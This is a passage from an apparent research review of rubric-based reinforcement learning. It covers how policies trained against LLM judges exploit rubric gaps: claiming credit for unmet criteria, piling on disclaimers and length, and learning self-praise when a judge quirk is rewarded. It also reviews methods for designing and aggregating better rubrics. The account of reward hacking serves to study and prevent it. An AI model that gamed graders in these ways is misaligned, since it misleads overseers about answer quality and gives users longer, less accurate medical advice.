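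Designers should also choose carefully which measurements to optimize. Merging criteria made rubrics worse but raised their average relevance, because each merged criterion touched on more of the task. A model trained to write rubrics and rewarded for average relevance would learn to write long, compound criteria that judges cannot apply consistently.

### Whether experts' weights are backwards

In the RIFT study, Aich and colleagues compared the weights that human rubric writers had chosen for the undamaged rubrics with the simulated panel's votes on how essential each criterion was. The average correlation was only 0.195. In 12 of the 60 rubrics, every criterion had the same vote ratio, so no correlation could be calculated. In 10 of the other 48, the correlation was negative, meaning the writers tended to give more weight to criteria the panel considered less essential.

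This finding is weaker evidence of bad rubrics than it sounds. When a human expert's weights conflict with GPT-5.5's votes, either could be wrong. The check with other language models covered three kinds of damage to the wording but did not test the weights. Five votes per criterion also allow only six possible ratios, so one changed vote could turn a slightly positive correlation negative. And a criterion can be essential without deserving much weight, such as a requirement that a report be in a particular file format.

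The researchers also calculated what share of the full score a response would keep if it failed only the essential criterion with the lowest weight. The average was 95%, largely because the score adds up many criteria. In a rubric with 20 equally weighted criteria, failing any one lowers the score by 5%. If the failed criterion is the one about calling an ambulance, 95% is far too high, and better weights would only partly solve the problem.

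Human experts could check the claim about weights at modest cost. Several specialists in each field could vote on which criteria are essential in the 10 suspect rubrics and in 10 others, without seeing the weights. Their votes would show whether the authors or the simulated panel had misjudged the criteria.

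## What training runs reveal about gaps in rubrics

Reading a rubric can show that something is missing from it, but not whether a policy will exploit the gap. In May 2026, researchers at the data company Scale AI looked for such gaps by training models on rubrics and tracking how their answers changed. With a weak judge, the policy increasingly earned credit for things its answers didn't do. A better judge prevented most of that, but strong models still preferred the medical answers the policy had written before training. Later experiments found the same preference in medicine, but also showed how much it depends on the judges' instructions. Researchers disagree about its cause.

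### Two comparisons

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on prompts with machine-written rubrics from RubricHub. The medical set had 12,519 training prompts and 1,391 test prompts, and the science set had 19,806 and 2,201. In each field, they trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same. GPT-4o-mini is much cheaper to run, which is partly why developers still use weak judges.

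Three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, formed a reference panel that never contributed to the reward. To measure judge error, the panel applied the same rubrics to the same responses as the training judge. To look for gaps in the rubrics, it compared the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's, once with the rubric and once without it. If strong judges prefer one answer with the rubric and the other without it, the rubric probably leaves out something that affects their judgment.

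### Credit for things the answer didn't do

Every 25 updates, the researchers graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts and looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

The sums run over all criteria for all prompts, and $w$ is a criterion's weight. $N_t$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at checkpoint *t* but didn't at the previous one, and $J_t$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the judge newly credits criteria worth 10 points and the panel unanimously rejects 4 points' worth, the rate is 40%. This is a conservative estimate because it requires the panel to be unanimous.

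| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The exploitation rate can rise without more errors, because it also rises when the policy runs out of real improvements to make. But the scores show that training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge eventually did some harm. In medicine, the panel's score for that policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by update 250, then fell to 0.36 by update 450, while GPT-4o-mini's own score kept rising. On HealthBench, the policy peaked at update 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge kept nearly all of its gain. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise in exploitation under GPT-4o-mini, so the problem isn't limited to very small models.

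Yang and colleagues found a similar divergence with the newer Qwen3 models. In their main medical run, the score given by GPT-4o-mini reached 72%, while the score given by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stronger judge, peaked at 31% around update 240 and then declined. They point out that a constant bias in the stronger judge couldn't explain this pattern, because it would shift the whole curve without changing its shape.

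Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the reason for each of 53,447 wrong credits, and sorted the descriptions into three patterns:

- **Partial satisfaction of a compound criterion (36.0%).** The criterion asks for several things and the response supplies only some of them.
- **Treating implicit content as explicit (34.6%).** The response never makes the required statement, but the judge infers it from context.
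- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The response is on the right topic or mentions a related idea, but doesn't make the specific point.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three patterns occurred in nearly the same proportions. Both judges had instructions to fail a compound criterion unless the response met every part, except when the parts were a list of examples. RIFT also treats compound criteria as a fault, and designers can prevent much of the first pattern by splitting them. The other two patterns depend more on the judge, and ECD would help mainly by getting designers to test the judge on near misses before training.

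*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a clear case of the second pattern. A patient asked how often to have checkups after a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric required the response to ask where the patient lived. The response only said that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gave it credit for that requirement.

They also tested how much a judge's verdict depends on the content a criterion requires. GPT-5.5 removed that content from 1,000 responses that had earned credit for it. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the edited responses, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini credited 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 removed only generic statements, the two judges credited 93.1% and 95.0%. Some of the original credits may have been wrong, but either way the verdicts depended surprisingly little on whether the response met the criterion.

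*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* provides causal evidence that judge bias can do this kind of damage. The researchers added a bonus for one known quirk, such as self-praise, to an ordinary judge's score. Six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking, which began between updates 68 and 478. It tended to begin sooner when the quirk already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. The policy that learned to praise itself scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after the same training without the bonus.

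Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a warning sign that doesn't require a judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and calculate how much less probable those answers would be if it hadn't seen the rubric. This gap in probability shrinks as the policy learns to write as though it had read the rubric. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 updates of the panel score's peak, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training. But the gap can't be used to detect a fault in the rubric itself. With the stronger judge, it kept shrinking until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original medical answers to the final ones.

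### Higher scores and less popular answers

When the panel followed the rubric, it preferred the policy trained with the stronger medical judge on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
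| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The medical policy's overall quality dropped roughly twice as much when it was trained with a bad judge, GPT-4o-mini, as when it was trained with a better one. In science, quality fell even with a good judge, and the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained model.

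To find out what the rubrics rewarded, the researchers used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria for avoiding something, such as false statements or invented details, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, probably because a stock sentence is often enough to meet those criteria.

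With those weights, the gain on inclusion raised the score by about 13.4 points out of 100, and the decline on avoidance lowered it by about 0.2. Even if the policy had failed every remaining avoidance criterion, it would have lost only another 4.3 points.

The split somewhat understates how much the rubrics reward accuracy. About half of the total weight is on criteria that require a response to state a specific fact correctly, for example that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. But a response that does this can add three false statements about something else and lose almost no reward.

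*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same policy and rubric collection. In a small test, its training judge agreed with frontier models on rubric verdicts more closely than GPT-OSS-120B did. The trained policy beat the untrained one on 3.1% of medical prompts, and its answers were nearly four times as long. Its success rate rose by 15.0 points on inclusion criteria and fell by 3.2 on avoidance criteria, very close to the earlier results. In science, the trained policy won 38.6% of comparisons.

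### What the rubrics underrepresent

In psychometric terms, these rubrics underrepresent the construct. They assess completeness in detail but barely assess whether the rest of the answer is true, relevant or worth reading. The competency model is the part of ECD that should reveal this gap, because designers who had listed accuracy and focus as skills alongside completeness would see that those two had few criteria and little weight.

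Domain modeling should also help. When a response meets a criterion that rewards mentioning a fact, an obvious alternative explanation is that the response mentions everything. *RubricArmor* (2026) distinguishes essential criteria that a rubric omits from criteria so loose that a poor response can meet them. Designers are more likely to find the omissions by checking the competency model, and the loose criteria by looking for alternative explanations. Nobody has tested whether designers using ECD would have found the gaps in RubricHub.

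Noticing a gap is also easier than filling it. Some of the rubrics already included criteria such as "The answer contains no medically incorrect statements". A judge can fairly easily check whether a response mentions a particular fact, but applying this criterion requires verifying every claim. When Ryu and colleagues added two general criteria, one for accuracy and one for omitting unnecessary material, the win rate rose only from 3.1% to 4.3%. Designers would have to turn "accuracy" into criteria that a judge can apply and that affect the reward enough to matter.

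### Would other judges agree?

The claim that the answers got worse is based on language models' judgments, which depend on the instructions the models were given. Mahmoud and colleagues told the judges to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The correctness scale also counts errors, so an answer with one or two false claims scores 5, and one with three or four scores 3. If one claim in 20 is false, an answer with 20 claims contains one error and scores 5, while an answer with 60 claims contains three and scores 3, even though their error rates are the same.

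As the policy met more inclusion criteria, its answers contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false was essentially unrelated to the number of criteria met. Whether an answer with more true claims and more false ones is worse depends on the user. Someone with chest pain needs three correct instructions, while a medical student might accept an extra error in return for 40 more correct facts. Designers have to settle this trade-off when they define the construct. If they rely on a general-purpose judge prompt instead, they accept whatever trade-off is built into it.

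Ryu and colleagues' results show how much the judge prompt can change win rates. Two of their experimental rewards produced policies that wrote about 6,700 characters per answer, compared with 2,432 for the untrained model. These policies won 20.7% and 14.3% of medical comparisons with the judge prompt from the Scale AI study, but 88.6% and 65.2% with a prompt from earlier research. The researchers didn't report the standard rubric reward's win rate with the second prompt, which could be much higher than the 3.1% it got with the first.

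*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives better evidence that medical answers suffer. A language model still does the grading, but it applies criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. These criteria cover whether the response makes the right decision for the user, for instance whether it states an emergency referral clearly. Training on RubricHub's medical rubrics raised Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on the physicians' criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

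The researchers also had two models compare answers in four fields without a rubric. In the table, "appropriateness" is their name for the score on whether a response gets the important things right.

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna prefers the untrained model | Change in appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% | −28.9 |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% | −11.2 |
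| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% | +16.0 |

The judges' verdicts match for medicine and writing but contradict each other for science. Any claim that rubric training makes scientific answers worse therefore depends on which model is used as the judge. Writing improved, so training on rubrics doesn't inevitably cause the reversal.

The Scale AI study is also limited because its researchers checked the panel against human experts only on individual criteria, not on which of two whole answers is better, and trained each policy only once. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, agrees that a better judge can't repair a faulty rubric, but it lists the Scale AI study among several whose results rest on a single training run or a single pairing of policy and judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* largely addresses that concern for medicine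 by using three runs per method.

Physicians might also write better rubrics than RubricHub's. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench, whose physician-written rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on what a response should avoid, and found a weaker reversal. Among prompts where both kinds of judging produced a winner, the rubric favoured the trained policy while the rubric-free judges favoured the untrained model on 33%, down from 70% on RubricHub. But the policy had still trained on RubricHub, so this doesn't show what training on physicians' rubrics would do.

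### Missing criteria or a bad sum?

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the cause is correlational. For each prompt, they compared answers from eight points in training and found that answers meeting more inclusion criteria were also longer (a correlation of 0.53). But almost any two things that increase during training will correlate. Mahmoud and colleagues suggested testing the cause directly by changing the weights. When Ryu and colleagues raised the weights of avoidance criteria, the win rate reached only 8.5%. It reached 68.0% with a reward that also checked whether each sentence was necessary and correct. The imbalance in weights therefore can't be the whole explanation.

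*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the loss to the weighted sum, which lets a policy make up for missing the crucial decision with easy points elsewhere. Requiring groups of the same criteria to be met together recovered about a third of the loss in medicine. Length alone doesn't explain the loss, because a policy whose answers were 42% shorter did hardly any better on the physicians' criteria.

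But about two thirds of the loss remained, and one of the researchers' tests suggests that criteria were missing. Before any training, they edited answers to 300 medical prompts to recommend a risky, unnecessary test. The ordinary reward barely changed (+0.3 points), because no criterion penalized the recommendation. When the same criteria were grouped, the edit lowered the reward by only 1.4 points. It lowered the reward by 5.8 points when the researchers rewrote the groups and stated what would count as failure in each.

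## Training experiments that change what the rubric asks for

If missing or badly worded criteria cause some of this harm, better criteria should produce a better policy. Researchers have tried to improve criteria with methods that each resemble one step of ECD, such as consulting expert answers, restating what the user wants, or redesigning the prompts along with the criteria. The trained policies usually did better on outside benchmarks, but most experiments changed several things at once or had no ordinary rubric for comparison. Nobody seems to have compared rubrics built using all of ECD with ordinary ones.

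### Criteria written from reference answers

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones, both using reference answers. The instructions allowed up to 20 criteria per rubric, but the rubrics averaged 7.5.

The researchers compared these rubrics with three simpler rewards. In the first, the judge scored each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In the second, it compared the response with the reference answer before scoring it on the same scale. The third used the same four criteria for every prompt: the response had to be correct, complete, concise and useful.

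The best results came from showing the judge the prompt's own rubric and asking for a single mark. Compared with using a mark given without a rubric, this produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The advantage over the reference-answer reward was small. GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and on HealthBench, so part of the HealthBench gain may reflect answers that suited that judge. The GPQA-Diamond gain is more trustworthy because that test has an answer key.

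The four general criteria did worse than the prompt-specific ones. A competency model is also a list of general qualities, so designers who use ECD still have to work out what each quality would look like in a response to a particular prompt.

Gunjal and colleagues also trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which physicians had already written rubrics, and tested them on 1,000 others.

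| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Mark out of 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Mark out of 10, with the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Machine-written rubric, with the reference answer | 35.9% |

Reading a good answer before writing criteria is a small piece of domain analysis, and it raised scores by 3.9 points in this experiment. The choice of model to write the rubric mattered less. Without reference answers, rubrics from six models of very different sizes led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%, a range of 3.1 points.

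Models trained with physicians' rubrics did no better than those trained with machine-written ones, even though physicians had also written the test's criteria. The gap is probably too small to interpret, because training with apparently the same kind of machine-written rubric led to a score of 35.9% in this comparison and 37.2% in another.

In that other comparison, keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, but removing the criteria about common mistakes made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a language model has trouble anticipating the mistakes a policy will make. The designers of the dental simulation dealt with the same problem by watching novices work. Reward designers could read a few hundred of the policy's responses before writing criteria about mistakes.

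*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related criticism that when models write criteria from their own knowledge, the criteria tend to emphasize general qualities, such as clarity and relevance, and neglect the knowledge that the particular task requires.

### Stating the intent and testing each criterion

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes rubrics written by people who first work out what the user wants. The researchers work at Surge AI, which sells expert-written data of this kind and so has a commercial interest in the result.

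Their authors read several models' responses to a prompt, then restate what the user is asking for and why. In one example, someone wants to get better at Spanish but already reads and easily summarizes an economics article in the language. Criteria that took the request literally would reward lists of beginners' vocabulary. In ECD's terms, the authors state the claim before they choose the evidence, but they do this separately for each prompt and don't build a shared competency model.

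The author then tests every criterion by grading a reference response by hand and checking that the judge agrees. Next, the author edits the response so that the correct verdict flips, and checks that the judge's verdict flips too. One criterion required a poem without alliteration, and the judge flagged the words "his heart", so the author added a definition of poetic alliteration to the criterion.

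This is a practical way to apply ECD's idea of alternative explanations, and it would have caught many of the faulty credits Fan and Yoon found when they deleted the required content from responses. But it covers only the edits the author thinks of, and a policy may learn others.

Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 prompts, each with 10 to 40 criteria. GPT-5-mini was the judge.

| Test | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
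|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the same authors | 57.9% | 73.4% | 15.5 |
| AdvancedIF | 28.2% | 36.6% | 8.4 |
| MultiChallenge | 41.1% | 51.2% | 10.1 |

The trained model nearly matched an untrained model about 60 times its size (73.9%) on the held-out prompts. The gains on AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge are better evidence, because different people wrote those tests. AdvancedIF measures how well models follow complicated instructions, and MultiChallenge uses conversations of several turns. Although the training prompts had only one turn each, the share of MultiChallenge tasks on which the model kept to earlier instructions rose from 23.6% to 45.7%.

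The researchers compared the trained model only with the untrained one, so their results don't show how much the rules for writing criteria contributed. Ordinary rubrics for the same 900 prompts might have produced similar gains. The researchers note that an earlier project gained 6.7 points on AdvancedIF with machine-written rubrics, but they call the comparison suggestive because the models and training methods differed. They also trained only once, and they list which design decisions matter as an open question.

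They argue that people write better rubrics than models do, and cite a benchmark on which human-written rubrics were about 27 points more accurate with the same judge. Gunjal and colleagues found no such advantage for physicians' rubrics in training. Both results can be right, because the machine-written rubrics in the training comparison drew on reference answers, and a rubric that ranks more pairs of existing answers correctly doesn't necessarily train a better policy.

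### Designing prompts and criteria together

In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) rewrite the prompt before writing the rubric, which resembles the work of a task model. Most rubric writers take the prompts as given. Zhang and colleagues argue that this limits the criteria, because nobody can list everything a good answer to "explain machine learning" might contain.

Four strong models answer the original prompt, and another model extracts the key points from their answers. This model chooses one or two of the points and writes a realistic scenario in which a good response would have to reach them by reasoning. A model then writes the criteria by comparing a strong model's response with the policy's and looking for what the policy missed. Finally, a filter keeps only prompts on which the policy's pass rate is between 20% and 50%.

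In one example, the original prompt asked what testosterone level is safe in men. A rewriter without key points turned this into a request for the upper limit in a particular medical guideline. All four of the policy's sampled responses failed all six resulting criteria. With key points, the prompt became a case about an Olympic powerlifter with a high testosterone reading, and the criteria required the response to rule out natural causes and consider outside sources of the hormone. Ten of these 13 criteria distinguished between the four responses.

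Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 8,000 rewritten prompts and compared it with versions that lacked one part of the method. The main test, ArenaHard, compares models' answers to difficult requests in pairs.

| Training | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.0 | 51.6 |
| Original prompts with rubrics | 68.6 | 51.2 |
| Prompts reworded but not narrowed | 67.1 | 51.6 |
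| Scenarios written without key points | 73.6 | 57.4 |
| Rubrics written without the policy's response | 71.1 | 53.9 |
| No filter for difficulty | 69.7 | 56.1 |
| Full method | 76.5 | 58.9 |

Rubric training on the original prompts slightly lowered the hard-prompt score, while the full method raised it by 5.5 points. The full method also averaged 62.7 on three tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning, compared with 58.1 for rubric training on the original prompts and 56.4 for the starting model. These comparisons are the clearest evidence here that task design matters. However, the full method scored slightly lower than the starting model on a test of strict formatting instructions (82.3 versus 84.0).

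The key points come closest to stating the competence first, and they added only 2.9 points on hard prompts. Removing the difficulty filter lowered the score by 6.8 points. Testing programs similarly try out questions and drop those that are too easy or too hard, so a developer could get much of this benefit without a competency model.

The method also narrows the policy's training, since each rewritten prompt must have one definite core answer. For example, a user might ask about heartburn remedies and mention cold sweats. If a rewriter turned that question into a case for a doctor to diagnose, the policy would no longer have to recognise the danger without being prompted. Because the key points come from four other models' answers, anything they all leave out will probably be missing from both the prompt and the rubric.

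Zhang and colleagues also recommend stating the required content in the criterion itself. A judge can apply "Explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" by looking for that statement, but it has to know the science to apply "gives a scientifically accurate explanation". Judges agreed more closely on criteria that stated the content (an average kappa of 0.72) than on those that didn't (0.61), though there were only 59 of the latter.

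### Splitting broad criteria and removing duplicates

A rubric can also miss differences between responses because its criteria are too broad. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by splitting criteria repeatedly. A model writes a first rubric after reading the prompt and eight sample responses. If more than two of the eight meet a criterion, the model breaks it into narrower ones. One filter removes criteria that favour a weak model's responses over a strong model's, and another removes near-duplicates. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals. In the paper's tests, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

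The researchers justify these steps with an upper bound on the probability that a rubric prefers the worse of two responses:

$$P(\text{error}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{\Delta^2}{2V}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is how strongly the weighted criteria favour the better response on average, and $V$ is the variance of their combined noise. The bound shows why duplicates help so little. If *m* equally weighted criteria are equally informative and equally noisy, and the noise in any two has a correlation of $\rho$, then $\Delta^2/V$ is larger than for one criterion by a factor of

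$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If the criteria have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, seven are equivalent to 2.5 independent criteria, and 20 are equivalent to 3.0. With a correlation of 0.05, going from seven to 20 nearly doubles the equivalent number, from 5.4 to 10.3. Lengthening a rubric is therefore much more useful if the new criteria cover something different, and designers with a competency model could use it to look for skills that have few criteria.

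The bound assumes that every criterion favours the better response on average, which may stop being true during training.

Shen and colleagues first tested the rubrics on pairs of existing answers, with GPT-4o as the judge. On about 10,000 pairs that people had ranked, GPT-4o chose the preferred answer 67.1% of the time without a rubric, 55.2% with rubrics written from the prompt alone, and 64.7% with rubrics written with sample responses. With the split and filtered rubrics, it reached 71.2%. The criteria were weighted equally, so that improvement came from the criteria and not from their weights.

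Training on the new rubrics increased Qwen3-4B's reward by about 150 to 160%, compared with 10 to 20% for older rubrics. These percentages are weak evidence of quality because each policy's reward came from its own rubric. Outside tests are more informative, and the policy trained on the new rubrics had the best overall score on both BiGGen Bench, a general test of open-ended answers, and HealthBench-Hard, the difficult part of HealthBench. On HealthBench-Hard it gained 12.5 points for completeness but only 5.5 for accuracy, perhaps because these rubrics also mostly reward answers for what they include.

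The method fills gaps from sample responses, whereas ECD would start from the competence. If none of the eight sample responses warns about blood thinners, nothing in them will prompt the model to write a criterion about it. The filter that assumes the stronger model's answers are better has a related weakness, since it would discard a good criterion that rewards brevity if the stronger model wrote longer answers.

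### Pairs of prompts that differ in one fact

Fan and Yoon's MetaRubric tries to keep stock answers from earning credit. It pairs each training prompt with a copy that changes one relevant fact, such as the patient's age, and each version has its own rubric. A response that ignores the fact may do well on one prompt but should lose points on the other. In ECD terms, the task model varies one feature of the situation, and the evidence rules depend on that feature. The heart-attack prompts and their harmless look-alikes would work the same way.

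However, GRPO compares the responses to each prompt in a pair separately. Advice to call an ambulance can still earn full marks on the emergency prompt, and it can be penalized only among responses to the harmless prompt. The pair therefore helps only if some responses to the harmless prompt give better advice.

MetaRubric also changes how the judge gives credit. For each criterion, the judge separately scores whether the response satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it, and the lowest of these becomes the score for that criterion. After each stage of training, a model rewords unclear criteria, and the weights shift toward requirements the policy often misses.

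Fan and Yoon compared MetaRubric with GRPO using a fixed rubric, and with other training algorithms, including Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. PubMedQA is a set of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research.

| Test and model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA, Qwen3-4B | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| PubMedQA, Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
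| PubMedQA, Gemma-e2b | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| HealthBench-Hard accuracy, Qwen3-4B | 10.6 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| HealthBench-Hard accuracy, Qwen3-8B | 7.2 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| HealthBench-Hard accuracy, Gemma-e2b | 13.1 | 14.9 | 15.7 |

MetaRubric beat GRPO every time, but changing the algorithm alone produced most of the improvement. Each configuration was run only once, so the remaining differences could easily be due to chance.

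The experiment also can't show what the paired prompts contributed, because every version of MetaRubric that Fan and Yoon tested used them. There is some indirect evidence that they didn't help much by themselves. When the researchers kept the pairs and the evidence checks but froze the criteria and weights, Qwen3-4B's HealthBench-Hard score fell by 3.17 points to about 9.9, below the 10.6 for ordinary GRPO. On a test with dental X-rays, the frozen version also scored lower than ordinary GRPO, at about 22.0 compared with 23.2. Removing only the evidence checks lowered the scores on the two tests by 1.2 and 2.6 points.

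The reworded criteria don't explain the gain either. A new policy trained on the final rubric from the start scored 9.04 on HealthBench-Hard, barely above the untrained model's 8.83. Fan and Yoon suggest that the rubric helps because it changes along with the policy's mistakes. That would fit with how criteria tend to lose their value as evidence during training, but it also means that a good final rubric isn't enough.

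### Starting from the skills

Two recent experiments organize criteria around skills. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to sort the criteria from many prompts into shared capabilities. During training, the method tracks the policy's score on each capability and gives extra guidance on the weakest. This raised scores on scientific questions by up to 7.43 points over the starting model. The resulting set of capabilities resembles a competency model, but it is built from existing criteria, so it can't reveal a skill that no criterion mentions. ECD instead starts with the skills and derives the criteria from them.

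*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) bases its rubric on expert judgment. The researchers, working at the investment company Vanguard, trained a small model to rewrite questions so that a search system would find the right documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The explanations became four weighted criteria: the rewrite keeps the user's intent, keeps important names and details, is specific, and is well formed. Before training, the researchers checked that the judge's scores ranked good and bad rewrites as the experts had.

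Bansal and colleagues kept the model, data and training budget the same and changed only the reward. With a reward based on search results alone, the system's top three results included a document containing the answer for 71.9% of about 9,000 test questions, the same as with no rewriting. Adding the rubric raised this to between 73.6% and 74.0%, depending on the rubric's weight. Two judges not used in training also rated the final answers slightly higher. The questions covered general knowledge, not finance, and the experiment compared a rubric with no rubric. But Bansal and colleagues followed more of ECD's steps than most, and they measured success by something other than the rubric.

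### The comparison nobody has run

There still seems to be no experiment that trains the same policy on rubrics built with ECD and on ordinary rubrics for the same competence. Such a comparison is possible. In the *RubricArmor* experiments, several methods generated rubrics for the same 2,000 user prompts, and the researchers trained three policies on each method's rubrics. For the smallest policy, the best method's length-adjusted win rate was 6.57% higher, in relative terms, than the next best method's. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) reports a similar comparison of rubric generators. Neither comparison includes a method that starts from a competency model.

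*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closer, because it kept the policy and prompts the same and regrouped the criteria by the phases of a clinical protocol. But most of the change is in how the criteria combine, and the groups were formed from existing criteria.

A direct test could extend Brennan's bake-off to training, using one competence, such as judging how urgently a person with worrying symptoms needs care. Researchers would randomly assign clinicians to small teams. Half the teams would write rubrics directly and half would use ECD. Every team would have the same source material, the same language model to help with drafting, and the same number of hours, say 40. The ECD teams would have to build their competency model within those hours, because otherwise any advantage might come from the extra time. ECD is hard to learn, so those teams would need training first, and the other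 teams should get equally long training in ordinary rubric writing.

In the first stage, all the teams should write rubrics for the same prompts, with the same limit on the number of criteria and the same judge, weighted sum and training settings. In a second stage, the ECD teams could design their own prompts, and other teams could write ordinary rubrics for those prompts too. Researchers could then separate the effect of better tasks from that of better criteria, which the QUBRIC results suggest is worth doing.

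Using several teams matters more than using a large model. Suppose the scores of policies trained on different teams' rubrics have a standard deviation of 3 points, even when the teams use the same method. Researchers would then need about ten teams per method for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference between two methods. That means 20 training runs, which is affordable with a model of about 4 billion parameters.

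The outside measure should come from clinicians who have seen neither the rubrics nor the competency model. If they graded responses against the list of skills that the ECD teams used, those teams would have an unfair advantage. The clinicians could instead decide whether each response is safe to send to the user, without knowing which policy produced it. The test prompts should include emergencies, harmless messages that resemble emergencies, and messages that mention the danger only in passing.

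The clinicians should also grade the untrained model and several checkpoints from each run. Ordinary and ECD rubrics might produce equally good policies after 100 updates but policies of very different quality after 500, once the policies have had time to exploit gaps in the rubrics.

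## Training experiments that change how criteria are combined

A developer can keep every criterion in a rubric and still change the reward by combining the judge's verdicts differently. In ECD's terms, this changes the measurement model. Two methods published in 2026 do so by replacing the weighted sum with a probability model. Rubric Response Theory (RRT) estimates one hidden quality for each response from its whole pattern of verdicts. Graphical Event Aggregation for Rubric rewards (GEAR) reduces the credit for a criterion when the response probably hasn't met another criterion that it depends on. Policies trained with GEAR outscored policies trained on a weighted sum on all three benchmarks tested, whereas RRT clearly helped only one of three models.

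### Estimating quality from a pattern of verdicts

Yazdani and colleagues adapted RRT from item response theory, which testing programs use to infer a student's ability from right and wrong answers. The probability that a response meets a criterion is

$$P(\text{met}) = F\big(a(z - b)\big)$$

where $z$ is the response's quality and $F$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty, $b$, is the quality at which a response has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination, $a$, sets how sharply that chance rises with quality.

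The reward is the most probable value of $z$ given all the verdicts. The calculation starts from a prior, a bell curve centred on zero, and multiplies it by the probability of each verdict. Without the prior, a response that met every criterion would have infinite estimated quality. The calculation does not use the weights that the rubric's author chose.

A small neural network predicts $a$ and $b$ from the text of the prompt and the criterion, so RRT can handle rubrics it hasn't seen. The predicted difficulties had correlations of 0.38 to 0.48 with how often responses failed each criterion. Because these predictions go out of date as the policy changes, the researchers adjust the network after every update. They hold $a$ and $b$ fixed to estimate the quality of the latest responses, then hold those qualities fixed and adjust $a$ and $b$ to make the verdicts more probable.

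### Why the shape of the curve matters

With a logistic curve, RRT ranks responses exactly as a weighted sum would. If the prior has a variance of 1, the most probable quality satisfies

$$\sum_j a_j G_j = \sum_j a_j F\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big) + z$$

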